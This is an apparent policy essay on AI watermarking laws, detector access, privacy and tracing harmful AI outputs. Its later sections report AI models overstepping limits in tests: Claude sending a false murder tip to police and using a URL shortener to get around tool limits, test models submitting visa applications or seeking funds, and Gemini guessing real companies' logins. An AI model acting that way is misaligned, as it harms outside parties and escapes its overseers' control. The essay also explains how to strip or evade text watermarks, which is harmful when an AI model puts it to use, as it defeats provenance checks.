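| What does the tool report? | A probability and the passages concerned | A readable result and the kind of mark found | Any data about the system found in the file |

Both laws require a tool that reads marks, but neither requires a developer to investigate a particular item and give a reasoned yes or no. ElevenLabs went beyond what the California Act requires when it told an investigator that its tool had not made the Moss clip. A company that offered a working tool but refused to discuss the clip would still have met its obligation to provide a checker.

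When the result is a confirmation, the difference between providing a detection tool and answering directly is fairly small. If OpenAI's checker finds a signed label in a picture, the company has in effect confirmed that its system was involved, and the Code requires it to provide a signed record of that result. The law doesn't require the company to explain the result, for example by saying how often the detector makes mistakes, or whether the model wrote a text or only rewrote it.

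The laws give much less help to someone who needs a denial. A developer can comply with a detector that often misses the developer's own output, as long as it works as well as current technology reasonably allows. The developer doesn't have to search a log, and the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* bars it from keeping prompts in one. The Code also requires results that people can understand, so a tool that reported "not AI-generated" whenever it found no watermark would arguably breach it. But even a clearly worded "no match" is not a denial that the developer's model produced the content.

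EU regulators can demand a developer's documentation and access to its detector. A complaint can prompt them to use these powers, but their task is to check whether the company's marking and detection meet the legal standard. They might run the disputed item through the detector, but they would get the same result as anyone else. The rules do not require them to find out where a particular text came from.

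In the defamation case, EU law might help the woman learn which company's model wrote the accusations, but only if they were longer than 200 tokens and kept enough of their watermark, and she had access to the right detector. She would have to get the user's name by some other legal route. The European Commission says that Article 50(2) concerns how content came about, not who created it, and that developers should not process information about the creator for marking or detection.

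## Who may ask, whom to ask, and the privacy of the people checked

The EU's marking rules help the woman accused of theft only if she can run the right detector, and she usually can't run one for text. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* opens detectors for pictures, sound and video to the general public, but lets the companies that sign it limit their text detectors to a smaller group.

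### Who gets access

As a rule, anyone who might come across a system's output must be able to check it free of charge. A company can limit access if the output stays within a small group, as with a tool for a firm's own professionals. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may also charge people who send unusually many requests, if its detector is expensive to run.

The Code treats text differently because text watermarks are less reliable and weak results could mislead people. A signatory may reserve its text detector for verified experts with a legitimate need. Regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools, universities and civil society organisations must still get access, and so must "trusted flaggers", whose reports of illegal content must get priority from online platforms under EU law. The signatory may not charge any of these groups or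 cap the number of texts they submit. The restriction should last only until better text detectors become established, but the Code sets no date or error rate at which it would end.

Anthropic uses this exception. Its text detector is in private preview, and organisations request access through an online form. It names mostly the same kinds of bodies as the Code, though the only civil society groups it mentions are in the EU. It also gives access to some business customers who have to verify the marks in their own Claude output, and plans to widen access over time. In August the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported, in *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a broader plan for a free interface that would let users and third parties check text themselves. Stellman (2026) reported in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still couldn't test for the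 mark on 20 November.

Images from Google's and OpenAI's models are easier to check, as Android Authority (2026) notes, and OpenAI's public checker also takes audio. In May 2025 Google announced SynthID Detector, a portal that also covers text, and opened a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers.

Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, the EU's duties also apply to companies based elsewhere if people use their systems' output in the Union. An American company whose output is used there therefore has to provide a detector too. But the Code only requires access to the detector within the Union, so it doesn't entitle a student in Ohio to use it.

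The teacher can apply through her school, and Jeremy Moss can upload his clip to any public audio checker. The defamed woman and a student accused of cheating would have to persuade a fact-checker, a newspaper or a civil society group to run the check for them. An employer who wants to check a contractor's report isn't on the list either, unless the employer is a newspaper or a university.

### Whether everyone should be able to check text

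Open access would help people answer an accusation by letting them test the detector themselves. A student whose university flags her essay could run the detector on essays she wrote before the model existed and see whether it flags those too. Such tests are useful because, as Dao and colleagues found, one secret key can produce more false matches than the advertised average. Researchers could also measure the error rates of a company's detector directly instead of rebuilding it from a technical report. A freelancer who used Claude to edit a press release could check it for a mark before a client does.

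But cheats can also use an open checker to see when their edits have removed the mark. Paul Friedl, in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026), describes a "detection dilemma": the more people can use a detection tool, the easier it is to evade. Puccetti describes a more systematic way to evade detectors that rely on style, in which someone queries the detector many times and uses the results to train an open model to write text the detector misses.

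Restricting access to a watermark detector matters more when the watermark survives editing well. A student who changes a quarter of the words already escapes OpenAI's detector about five times in six. A public detector would let her check whether her edits had worked. It would help her more against a stronger watermark, because without it she couldn't guess how much editing was enough.

The Code encourages rate limits, but these help only a little, because a student might need only twenty checks to edit an essay until it is no longer detected, fewer than a teacher needs for a class of thirty. A developer could look for users who keep submitting slightly different versions of the same text, but the Code also requires it to delete each text right after the check, so in practice it can do little more than count each user's requests.

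Friedl also objects that the Code opens the wrong detectors, because determined deceivers have the most to gain from pictures, sound and video. But a forger who strips the watermark from a fake recording gets only a "no match", the same result as a genuine recording or a fake from an unmarked open model. As long as people don't treat that result as proof that a recording is real, closing the audio checkers would probably harm Moss more than the forger.

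With text, a bigger worry is how people will use weak results. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a hostile reader who tested 300 columns that a journalist wrote without AI would get about three matches to publish. Letting only experts run checks doesn't fully prevent this, since schools and newspapers get unlimited queries. The Code could limit the purpose of a check as well as the profession of whoever runs it, for instance by requiring a reason to suspect the particular text.

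A right to a second check would place little burden on developers. If a school or newspaper acts on a match, the author should receive the signed result and be able to have the same detector run on her earlier writing. If the detector isn't public, an independent body could run it for her.

### Which developer to ask

Even people with access have to know which company to ask, because each detector recognises only its own developer's mark. A teacher who suspects that a student used AI but doesn't know which product learns almost nothing when one of several dozen developers reports no match.

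Asking every developer about a text raises the chance of a false match. If all 103 signatories of the Code's part on marking ran a text detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent, and their errors were independent, about 64 percent of essays written without AI would get at least one false match.

The Code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. It allows them to adopt a common access method, so that a single tool can query many companies' detectors and interpret the answers. They can also put a publicly readable "signpost" in the output to show which detector to use. A group of companies can run a joint detector, provided that any other signatory can join. Signatories may also choose another solution that works comparably well.

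The signpost identifies the company, so the teacher runs one detector instead of a hundred and false matches don't accumulate. Signed labels on files already do this when they name the company. In plain text, the signpost would have to be a second watermark that anyone can read. Puccetti notes that such watermarks exist but are less robust than those with secret keys.

A signpost in text would also undermine the access rules, because anyone who could read it would learn that AI was involved, even if the developer reserved the detector for experts.

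Puccetti suggests a "centralized verifier", a website run by a trusted authority where people could submit a text. Developers would join voluntarily. The website would first look for a valid signed label and, if it found one, show the user its contents. Otherwise it would forward the text to every participating developer. Each would run its own detector and return the result, so no company would have to share its key.

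Participants in a workshop for the study thought a single standard might be too demanding for developers, so Puccetti also describes a decentralised version. Several approved organisations would each run a service with its own technical rules, and the authority would only decide which organisations to approve. A user might have to check more than one service, since each might cover only some developers.

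These arrangements differ in how many companies see the text:

| Arrangement | Who receives the text | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Asking one developer | That developer | Its own result |
| Central verifier | The authority and, unless the text has a valid signed label, every participating developer | Whether any participant recognises the text |
| Decentralised verifier | One approved organisation and the developers it covers | The same, for fewer developers |
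| Signpost | The developer it points to | That developer's result |
| Joint detector | Whoever operates it | Whether a member's model was involved, perhaps without naming the member |

If a manager submits an employee's complaint to a central verifier, a hundred companies could receive a copy. But the verifier could hide who is asking, because the developers would see only a request from the verifier. This would matter to a newspaper that has obtained an internal memo from an AI company and wants to know whether a chatbot wrote it. Without a verifier, the newspaper may have to send the memo to the company it came from, through an account that identifies the newspaper.

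### What happens to the submitted text

Under the Code, a developer must treat a submitted text as private, use it only for the check and delete it immediately afterwards. It may keep minimal records, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to protect the service. It must not collect more data about the user than the check requires, except to prevent abuse, to make sure the detector works, or for feedback or improvements that the user has chosen to support.

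California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, sets similar limits for pictures, video and sound. A developer may not keep a file submitted to its detection tool for longer than it needs to comply with the Act. It also may not collect personal information about the tool's users, except contact details from people who volunteer to give feedback. The tool may not display data in the file that could identify a person, such as a unique device number, and the developer may not store such data. The Act doesn't cover text, so it doesn't protect people who submit an essay or a letter.

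Users have to trust the company to delete what they send. The Code therefore encourages developers to design detectors that need only data derived from the item, which nobody can use to recover its meaning. Signed labels avoid this problem because users can check them without sending the file anywhere.

Hiding a text while checking its watermark is harder. Suppose the teacher's computer sent the developer only an ordinary hash of every run of five tokens, the amount of text that determines one token's scores in SynthID-Text. Because the runs overlap, a developer that guessed the first four tokens could try every token in its vocabulary until the first hash matched, then repeat this for each following token until it had the whole essay. Checking the essay in encrypted form, without decrypting it, would avoid this problem and takes far less computation than searching an encrypted log of billions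 of answers.

### The people whose text is checked

Teachers, managers and newspapers all submit other people's writing. Rules on deleting submitted text protect its confidentiality, but the author may worry more about the result of the check.

A yes alone can help identify an anonymous writer, even though Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user. If five of an office's 200 employees have a Claude account, a match on an anonymous complaint could narrow the suspects to those five.

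The style of a text can reveal its author. SFist (2026) reports that a Claude Opus model identified a writer from 125 words of her unpublished work. It did worse with her friends who had published little online. In one case it failed to name the author of a private message but picked out two of that person's close friends, who had written more in public. A whistleblower who knows this might have a chatbot reword her complaint to hide her style. A watermark in the reworded text would then give her employer an excuse to dismiss the complaint as machine-made.

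People who need more help with writing also end up with more marked text. A native speaker who has Claude fix only the commas will hand in a nearly unmarked report. A colleague who has Claude translate her report from Portuguese will hand in a fully marked one, and so will a worker with dyslexia who has Claude turn rough dictated notes into prose. Lower error rates wouldn't help either of them, because the matches are correct.

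The harm comes from rules that treat every use of AI as cheating, and a detector makes those rules easier to enforce. EU law already limits such rules for disabled workers, because employers must make reasonable accommodation for these workers, which may include letting them use a writing tool.

### The criticism of August 2026

Some Claude users cancelled their subscriptions when Anthropic announced the watermark. One of them, Arturo Villarroya, works in public policy and had been paying at least $100 a month. According to 凤凰网, which relayed interviews by Business Insider, he feared that his own writing would carry the mark even if Claude had only translated it, checked the spelling or corrected the citations. He thought this could cause problems in universities and workplaces with strict rules on AI. Shah (2026), in *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions*, describes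 similar worries among freelancers, developers and consultants whose clients might question who wrote their work.

These users overestimate the risk for spelling, citations and computer code, but they are right about translation.

Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, worries that the mark reduces every use of AI to a yes or no and gives people who dislike AI a way to accuse anyone who uses it. He has no sympathy for people who wanted to pass off AI text as their own. In his view, the EU was aiming at deepfakes, which have turned out to be a minor problem, and the mark harms people who use the tools properly.

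Masnick probably underrates deepfakes, given the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. His point about yes-or-no answers is stronger. The Code lets developers report how much of a text their model produced, and where. But one sentence is usually too short for a reliable result, as Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* explains, so the detector can't reliably show which sentences came from Claude.

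So far, though, few of the people Masnick worries about can use Anthropic's text detector, and they don't need it to accuse someone. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that Substack has built Pangram's style detector into its platform and that LinkedIn is testing a button labelled "seems like AI slop". A writer can't easily disprove a reader's hunch, but a developer's detector at least has an error rate that somebody can measure.

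Stan, who objected to marks on proofread emails, also points out that the EU lets a publisher run an article written entirely by AI without a label if a named person takes responsibility for it. But even without a label, an article from Claude would carry a watermark, which a reader with access to the detector could find. Wider access to the detector would therefore answer part of Stan's complaint, though it would also expose more people to the accusations that Masnick fears.

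Defenders of marking can reply that people sometimes need to know what they are reading, as Knott and colleagues argued when they compared detection to food labels. That need justifies checking a student's essay, but it hardly justifies checking a colleague's email, because the reader needs to know only whether the contents are correct.

### Confirming origin and naming the user

Privacy objections become much stronger if the developer's answer includes a name. Claude's watermark can't supply one, and the Code encourages signatories to leave private information out of signed labels unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks to include it. But a log can supply a name, and so could a file's metadata, as Puccetti points out.

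A duty to confirm should therefore cover only whether the model was involved. The defamed woman shouldn't have to prove a legal claim to get that answer, since it reveals nobody's account and she needs it to decide whether to go further.

Learning the user's name should require a court order. American courts already have a test for identifying anonymous internet users. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a software company sued people who had criticised it under false names on a Yahoo message board and sought their identities. A New Jersey appeals court held that the company must try to notify the writers, specify the exact statements it is suing over and produce evidence for every element of its claim. A court must then weigh the writer's right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the need for the name. Dendrite lost because it could not show that the messages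 had harmed it.

This test would suit a chatbot's log if the woman also had to show that the user probably requested the accusation or spread it. On a message board, the account holder has usually written and published the message, but a chatbot's user may have asked a harmless question and received a false accusation in reply, or may have drafted something that another person published. The woman can't see the log, so a judge could read the matching entry privately before deciding whether to release the name.

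A watermark match alone should not be enough to identify anyone, since people can forge marks and a mark doesn't show which account produced the text. The order should cover only the entries that match the disputed text, not the user's other conversations. Police should need whatever warrant or order the law normally requires for customer records, even though the Code gives them free use of the detector.

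Such a procedure can take longer than the developer keeps its chats. A court could order the developer to preserve the matching entry while the case is pending. This would affect one user, unlike the order in the newspapers' case, which kept everyone's deleted chats. But the woman would have to reach a judge before the developer deleted the entry.

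## Holding people and companies to account for harmful outputs

The woman accused of theft wants to know which chatbot wrote the texts so that she can hold somebody responsible for them. Tracing the texts to a responsible person takes several steps, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

### From an item to a responsible person

| Step | Evidence that supports it | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
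| From the item to a model | Watermark, signed label, match in the developer's log | Rewording, forged marks, unmarked models |
| From the model to an account | Log with account details | Deleted chats, zero-retention contracts, downloaded models |
| From the account to a person | Payment data, phone number, network address | False names, shared or stolen accounts, VPNs that hide a user's location |
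| From the person to legal responsibility | Prompts, proof of who published the item, intent, harm | A harmless question, or publication by somebody else |

A watermark helps the woman only with the first step, learning which company's records to ask a judge for. If OpenAI's detector finds a match in the accusations, any of the more than a billion people who use its models each week could have generated them.

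Some cases are lost at each step of tracing a harmful text to a person. Suppose a detector finds the watermark in 80 percent of harmful texts, the developer still has the chat in half of those cases, and half of the accounts behind those chats lead to a real name. Then only one harmful text in five leads to a person.

The account holder may also not be the person who ordered the output. Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, told NBC News that a political consultant had paid him to make the recording for the fake Biden calls, which he did with ElevenLabs' software. ElevenLabs' records could lead to whoever held the account, but not to the consultant. The consultant, Steve Kramer, admitted his role and was fined $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in June 2025.

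Confirming that a model produced an output also does little to establish whether its developer is liable. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation. Nobody disputed that ChatGPT had produced the accusation, but in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had quickly worked out that the claim was false and never published it, ChatGPT had warned him that it could make mistakes, and Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

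The woman's case is stronger than Walters' because the accusations against her are public. But to win against whoever published them, she would have to prove the same things whether a chatbot or a person wrote them. A defamation claim depends on whether the statement was false, who spread it, how careless they were and what harm it did. Whether a chatbot wrote the accusations matters most when it also invented them, since the developer may then be the only party worth suing.

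### The false tip in Philadelphia

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its tip to the Philadelphia police while carrying out a test for Anthropic, so there was no user to trace through an account. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out sending a form.

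The three-sentence tip reached the site on 18 July at 11:27 p.m. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The page contained no description of a perpetrator, and the police could not have replied because the model left the name and contact fields empty.

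Anthropic found the tip in its own records. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), the company began reviewing transcripts of its models' test runs in July, starting with cybersecurity tests in which the model was not supposed to have internet access. It then widened the review to tests where Claude could reach the internet. It looked first for incidents as serious as those it had reported on 30 July and 9 September, found none, and then searched for milder cases.

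That search found the tip on 28 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. Anthropic's own report dates the sharing of the finding to 8 October, perhaps referring to the meeting. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

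The delay was 81 days, and 72 of them passed before Anthropic knew that anything had happened. This is a poor result given that Anthropic had the full transcript, no customer's privacy was at stake, and the model had not tried to hide what it did. Logs are of little use until somebody searches them, and neither the police nor Anthropic had a reason to look for a false murder tip.

The police could not have traced the tip from its text alone. Anthropic still listed Haiku 4.5 as unmarked in late September, so there was no watermark to find. The EU's marking rules would not have required one, since they don't cover browser actions or very short texts. Even a watermark as strong as OpenAI's would be detected in fewer than one in five texts of about 40 tokens, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. A careful detective might have noticed that the tip referred to a description that didn't exist,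 but people also send the police invented tips, so this would not have shown that a model wrote it.

The website's records were a better lead. Web servers usually store each visitor's network address, and investigators with a subpoena may be able to trace an address belonging to a company or cloud service to a customer. However, a tip site may deliberately store little about its visitors to protect witnesses. The tip also went to the spam folder and never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, where the police would have assessed it, so nobody opened an investigation.

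According to Rijo, one outsider did contact Anthropic first: the operator of da.gd, a service that shortens web addresses. Claude had been using it to get around limits in one of its tools. Someone who runs a service that handles many requests from one source can notice a pattern, whereas the police had a single message.

Assigning legal responsibility is the hardest step in this case. Pennsylvania law makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none, so a person who sent that tip could face charges. But no Anthropic employee knew about the tip when the model sent it, and Anthropic believes the model was producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone. There was also little damage to claim for, because the police found no breach of their systems. In practice, Anthropic answered for the tip through bad publicity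 and changes to its testing. It shut down the process that had sent the tip and added a validation step for future tests.

Outsiders can check very little of this account. Rijo points out that Anthropic's report omits how many incidents the company found and how many transcripts it reviewed. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic allowed more scrutiny of its more serious cybersecurity incidents. It gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for METR's own investigation, and published one transcript for anyone to analyse.

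### OpenAI traces two influence campaigns

On 8 October 2026, the day before Anthropic's report, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. The company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one run from Russia and one from Iran. Nobody had required it to do this. It started with suspicious accounts and traced them to the items, the reverse of the other cases.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research platform in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and appeared to control it through an invented person called Mia Clark. OpenAI learned a great deal from their accounts. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian, connected through VPNs because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, and had the model produce fake leaked documents and scripts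 for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models for campaign content. People in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, had done much of the published research themselves.

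A duty to answer questions about particular items would not have uncovered most of this. If a journalist in Bolivia had asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT wrote one of the center's articles, the accurate answer would often have been no, and she might have taken that as a sign that the center was genuine. The evidence that exposed the operation was in reports the public never saw. Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that OpenAI's findings provided information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

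The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to offer articles to online publications, and OpenAI found nearly 100 published or republished pieces in about a dozen outlets. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, draft pitches to editors and write batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. A detector could have helped the editors, but a match would have shown only that a contributor had used ChatGPT, as many honest freelancers do. The seven journalists were exposed because the operators used the same accounts for all of them.

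Outsiders can verify part of the Russian case because the fakes, the fact-checks and the denials are public, but they can't check the account records, which OpenAI shared only with the authorities. The Iranian case is even harder to verify because OpenAI named none of the outlets, so their readers can't find out which articles to distrust.

OpenAI cited evidence linking the Russian operation to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, reportedly a successor to the influence network of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, but did not firmly attribute the operation to anyone. It identified no individual or organisation behind the Iranian accounts. Even a developer with full access to its own logs may learn only a user's language, rough location and a false name.

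### What happens when somebody asks a developer

Documented requests about one specific output are rare, and the clearest example comes from a criminal case that Forbes reported in October 2025. US Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of child abuse websites. The suspect told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and he shared some of his prompts and the model's replies. These were unrelated to the crime and included a comic poem. The investigators obtained a search warrant ordering OpenAI to hand over details of the account behind those exchanges, and the company supplied some data. They did not need it to identify him, because he had revealed enough about his life in conversation.

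The warrant shows that an output can lead investigators to an account if the developer has a log. The outputs in this case were harmless, though, so the same method could identify any chatbot user who once shared a reply with a stranger, which is a good reason to require a judge's approval.

Relatives of victims have less power. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had posted some of his conversations with ChatGPT online, and her estate claims that the chatbot fed his delusions about her. According to the estate's lawsuit, filed that December, OpenAI declined to give it the full chat history. The estate knew without a watermark which model had written the replies, but it had to sue for a chance of getting the rest of the conversation.

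Elected officials can publicly ask companies for information. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, refers to his demand of 10 August 2026 for information about Anthropic's security incidents and to an Anthropic document dated 24 August. His office still asks how one of the company's models tried to obtain funds, how close it came to succeeding, and what rules determine when Anthropic must report an incident to the people affected. A single member of Congress can't compel a company to reply, since only committees can issue subpoenas, but a public letter makes it awkward not to reply.

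Newspapers also rely on pressure to hold AI companies to account. During a security test in May 2026, Google's Gemini guessed the login details of websites belonging to three real companies. Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report by The Verge. The story appeared in September, about four months after the test. Google said the model had stopped each time.

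None of these people asked whether a model had written an anonymous item. The investigators had the suspect's account, the estate had the posted chats, and the congressman and the Journal already knew which company to approach. Someone with an unsigned text has no such information, which may be why requests of this kind hardly appear in the public record.

### What the law can already force out of a developer

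American police can obtain basic account details, such as a name, payment data and connection records, with a subpoena, but they generally need a warrant for the contents of stored messages. They can also require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, renewable once, so that the developer doesn't delete the chat while they seek a subpoena or warrant. These powers come from a 1986 law written for email and computing services, and it isn't clear how far it covers chatbots.

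An EU regulation on electronic evidence has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. It is unclear which chatbots the regulation covers, because it focuses on communication and data storage services.

People outside law enforcement must usually go to court to get a developer's records. A party to a lawsuit can demand documents from its opponent, as the newspapers did with ChatGPT's logs, and can subpoena a company outside the lawsuit. The woman could sue an unnamed defendant and then ask the court to order the developer to identify the account. If she lived in Europe, she could first use her right under the GDPR to see the personal data a company holds about her. The company has to reply within a month, but it could object that searching other users' chats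 would expose those users.

A new EU directive on product liability counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This might help a family in a case like the Adams estate's, but it would not help the woman, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not a damaged reputation.

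Other laws require developers to report incidents without being asked. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers:

- theft or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
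- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

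The false tip fits none of California's categories because nobody died, there was no loss of control in the legal sense, and the model deceived the police, not Anthropic. If the deadlines had applied, Anthropic would have met California's with six days to spare and missed New York's by six days. Neither law would have shortened the 72 days before discovery, because the deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident.

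Under that trigger, a developer that reviews its transcripts thoroughly will have more to report than one that never looks. Anthropic found the tip only because it widened a review to include milder incidents, which no reporting deadline required. A reporting duty should therefore come with a duty to monitor, at least for models that act on other people's websites.

A new US federal task force has since told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour and fix it immediately, after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of hacks, breaches and similar events. But the task force did not discuss any new laws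 or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). President Trump has described the accord that the task force builds on as "morally binding".

All these channels send information to governments. Neither SB 53 nor the task force's planned system is designed to notify individual victims that a model harmed them, and California exempts the reports from its public records law. Philadelphia learned of the tip because Anthropic chose to notify each agency involved. A small business or individual whose website a model had misused would also depend on the developer choosing to notify them.

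Data protection law suggests a way to close this gap. Under the GDPR, a company that suffers a serious data breach has to tell the people it puts at high risk as well as the regulator. A similar rule could require an AI developer to notify anyone whose systems its model had entered, or to whom it had sent false information, once the developer could identify them. The rule would cover the police tip but not the woman's case, since the developer doesn't know what its customers do with a text.

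Nearly every other way of getting an answer fails her as well. The harm to her is far below the threshold of the incident laws, California's checking tool doesn't work on text, and a lawsuit could cost her more than she can hope to recover. If her local police don't treat the accusations as a crime, nobody with the power to demand an answer will do so.

### Whether traceability deters misuse

Supporters of a duty can argue that people will misuse chatbots less if they expect somebody to trace the result. This is plausible, since Nagin (2013), reviewing research on crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, concluded that a high chance of getting caught deters people more than a severe punishment does. A duty to answer could raise that chance.

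It is unclear how much a duty to answer would raise the chance of identifying the person responsible. In the earlier illustration, only one in five harmful texts that somebody asked about led to a person. If one victim in ten asks, the figure falls to one in fifty. The people with the most to hide can lower it further by deleting the chat, rewording the text or downloading a model, after which a duty to answer would not help identify them.

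Direct evidence is scarce. The marking rules took effect only in August 2026, and developers added marks to many existing models later than that, so nobody has had time to compare misuse before and after. OpenAI had been publishing reports on influence campaigns for more than a year when the first article by the invented Iranian journalists appeared in July 2025, and the operators went on using ChatGPT until October 2026. Publicity evidently didn't deter them, but there is no count of the people who gave up or never started.

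Some Claude users cancelled their subscriptions in August because of a mark, even though it doesn't identify them. Most of those who cancelled had nothing to hide, and some considered switching to Chinese models. Marks can therefore put people off a service without reducing misuse, and a determined propagandist has at least as much reason to switch.

Deterrence is more likely to work on ordinary users, who take few precautions. A student who believes that her teacher can check an essay may decide not to submit one written by AI, whatever the true detection rate. A university could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of its classes that it will run their essays through a developer's detector, then comparing how many essays in each half carry a mark. The result would show how well the warning works, although some students who seemed to have stopped using AI would only have reworded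 their essays.

A duty might also change what developers do, because a company that expects outsiders to trace harmful actions back to it has a reason to prevent them. After its review, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations and built software that, in its own tests, blocked every case the company had described. Its own review prompted these changes, so they can't show what a legal duty would achieve. Google said nothing until a newspaper called, which is a better argument for a duty because it shows how long a company may wait when nothing obliges it to speak.

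## Why developers may prefer not to answer

By about mid-2023, OpenAI had a text watermark ready to switch on in ChatGPT, but it did not announce one for the public until October 2026. Its reasons for holding back are better documented than any other developer's because the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 on internal documents it had seen.

### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

According to the Journal, OpenAI had debated the project for roughly two years, and the tool had been ready for about a year. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes the passage in which one insider said, "It's just a matter of pressing a button." The Verge explained the delay more bluntly in its headline, saying that ChatGPT's users could get caught.

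The newsletter item *OpenAI's unreleased ChatGPT detector* puts the detector's reported accuracy at 99.9 percent, provided that ChatGPT had written enough new text. The amount of text matters a great deal. Rijo reports that doubling the length of psychology passages from 200 to 400 tokens raises the detection rate of textGrain, OpenAI's current watermark, from about 80 to about 95 percent. The rates for mathematics are substantially lower. The 99.9 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a short essay, or one that a student has edited.

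OpenAI also had two surveys from April 2023, which Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes from the Journal. In a worldwide survey, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In a survey of ChatGPT users, 69 percent thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. The results are compatible, since a person can want teachers to be able to check essays without wanting anyone to check her own emails.

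OpenAI responded to the Journal's article by updating its May 2024 blog post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*. The updated post said the watermark withstood local changes such as paraphrasing, but not translation or a rewrite by another AI model. A user could also ask ChatGPT to insert a special character between all the words and then delete the characters. This works because the watermarking software bases each choice of token on the preceding tokens, and deleting the characters removes many of those.

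OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI because English is not their first language. A spokesperson called the method "technically promising" but said it had important risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT*.

These worries make a reasonable case against a public detector, which would mostly catch people who took no precautions. They don't explain why OpenAI couldn't have let a few approved researchers use the tool in 2024, as it has done since October 2026. The user survey is a more likely explanation. Columbia Journalism Review contrasted the delay with OpenAI's 2023 promise to the White House to develop ways of identifying AI content, but that promise covered only audio and visual content, so OpenAI did not break it by withholding a text tool.

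### Did customers leave?

Willison argued in 2024 that a text watermark would be ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because determined cheats could switch to a model without one. Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 tested the claim about competitive disadvantage, since Claude's new models would mark their text while ChatGPT's was still unmarked. This is close to the situation in OpenAI's survey question.

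Dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions, and Business Insider interviewed four of them. Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in the Czech Republic, worried that a watermark on his work for clients could lead to contract penalties, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Criticized For Adding Watermarks to Text that Claude Generates*. Richard Echols, an AI consultant in Georgia, objected to watermarks on documents he had only edited with Claude.

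Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it had seen no overall increase in cancellations. Anthropic said this within days of the announcement, too early to count people who let a subscription lapse later or businesses that take months to change supplier. OpenAI's survey also asked about using ChatGPT less, not about cancelling. Still, Anthropic could hardly have said this if close to 30 percent of Claude's customers had left.

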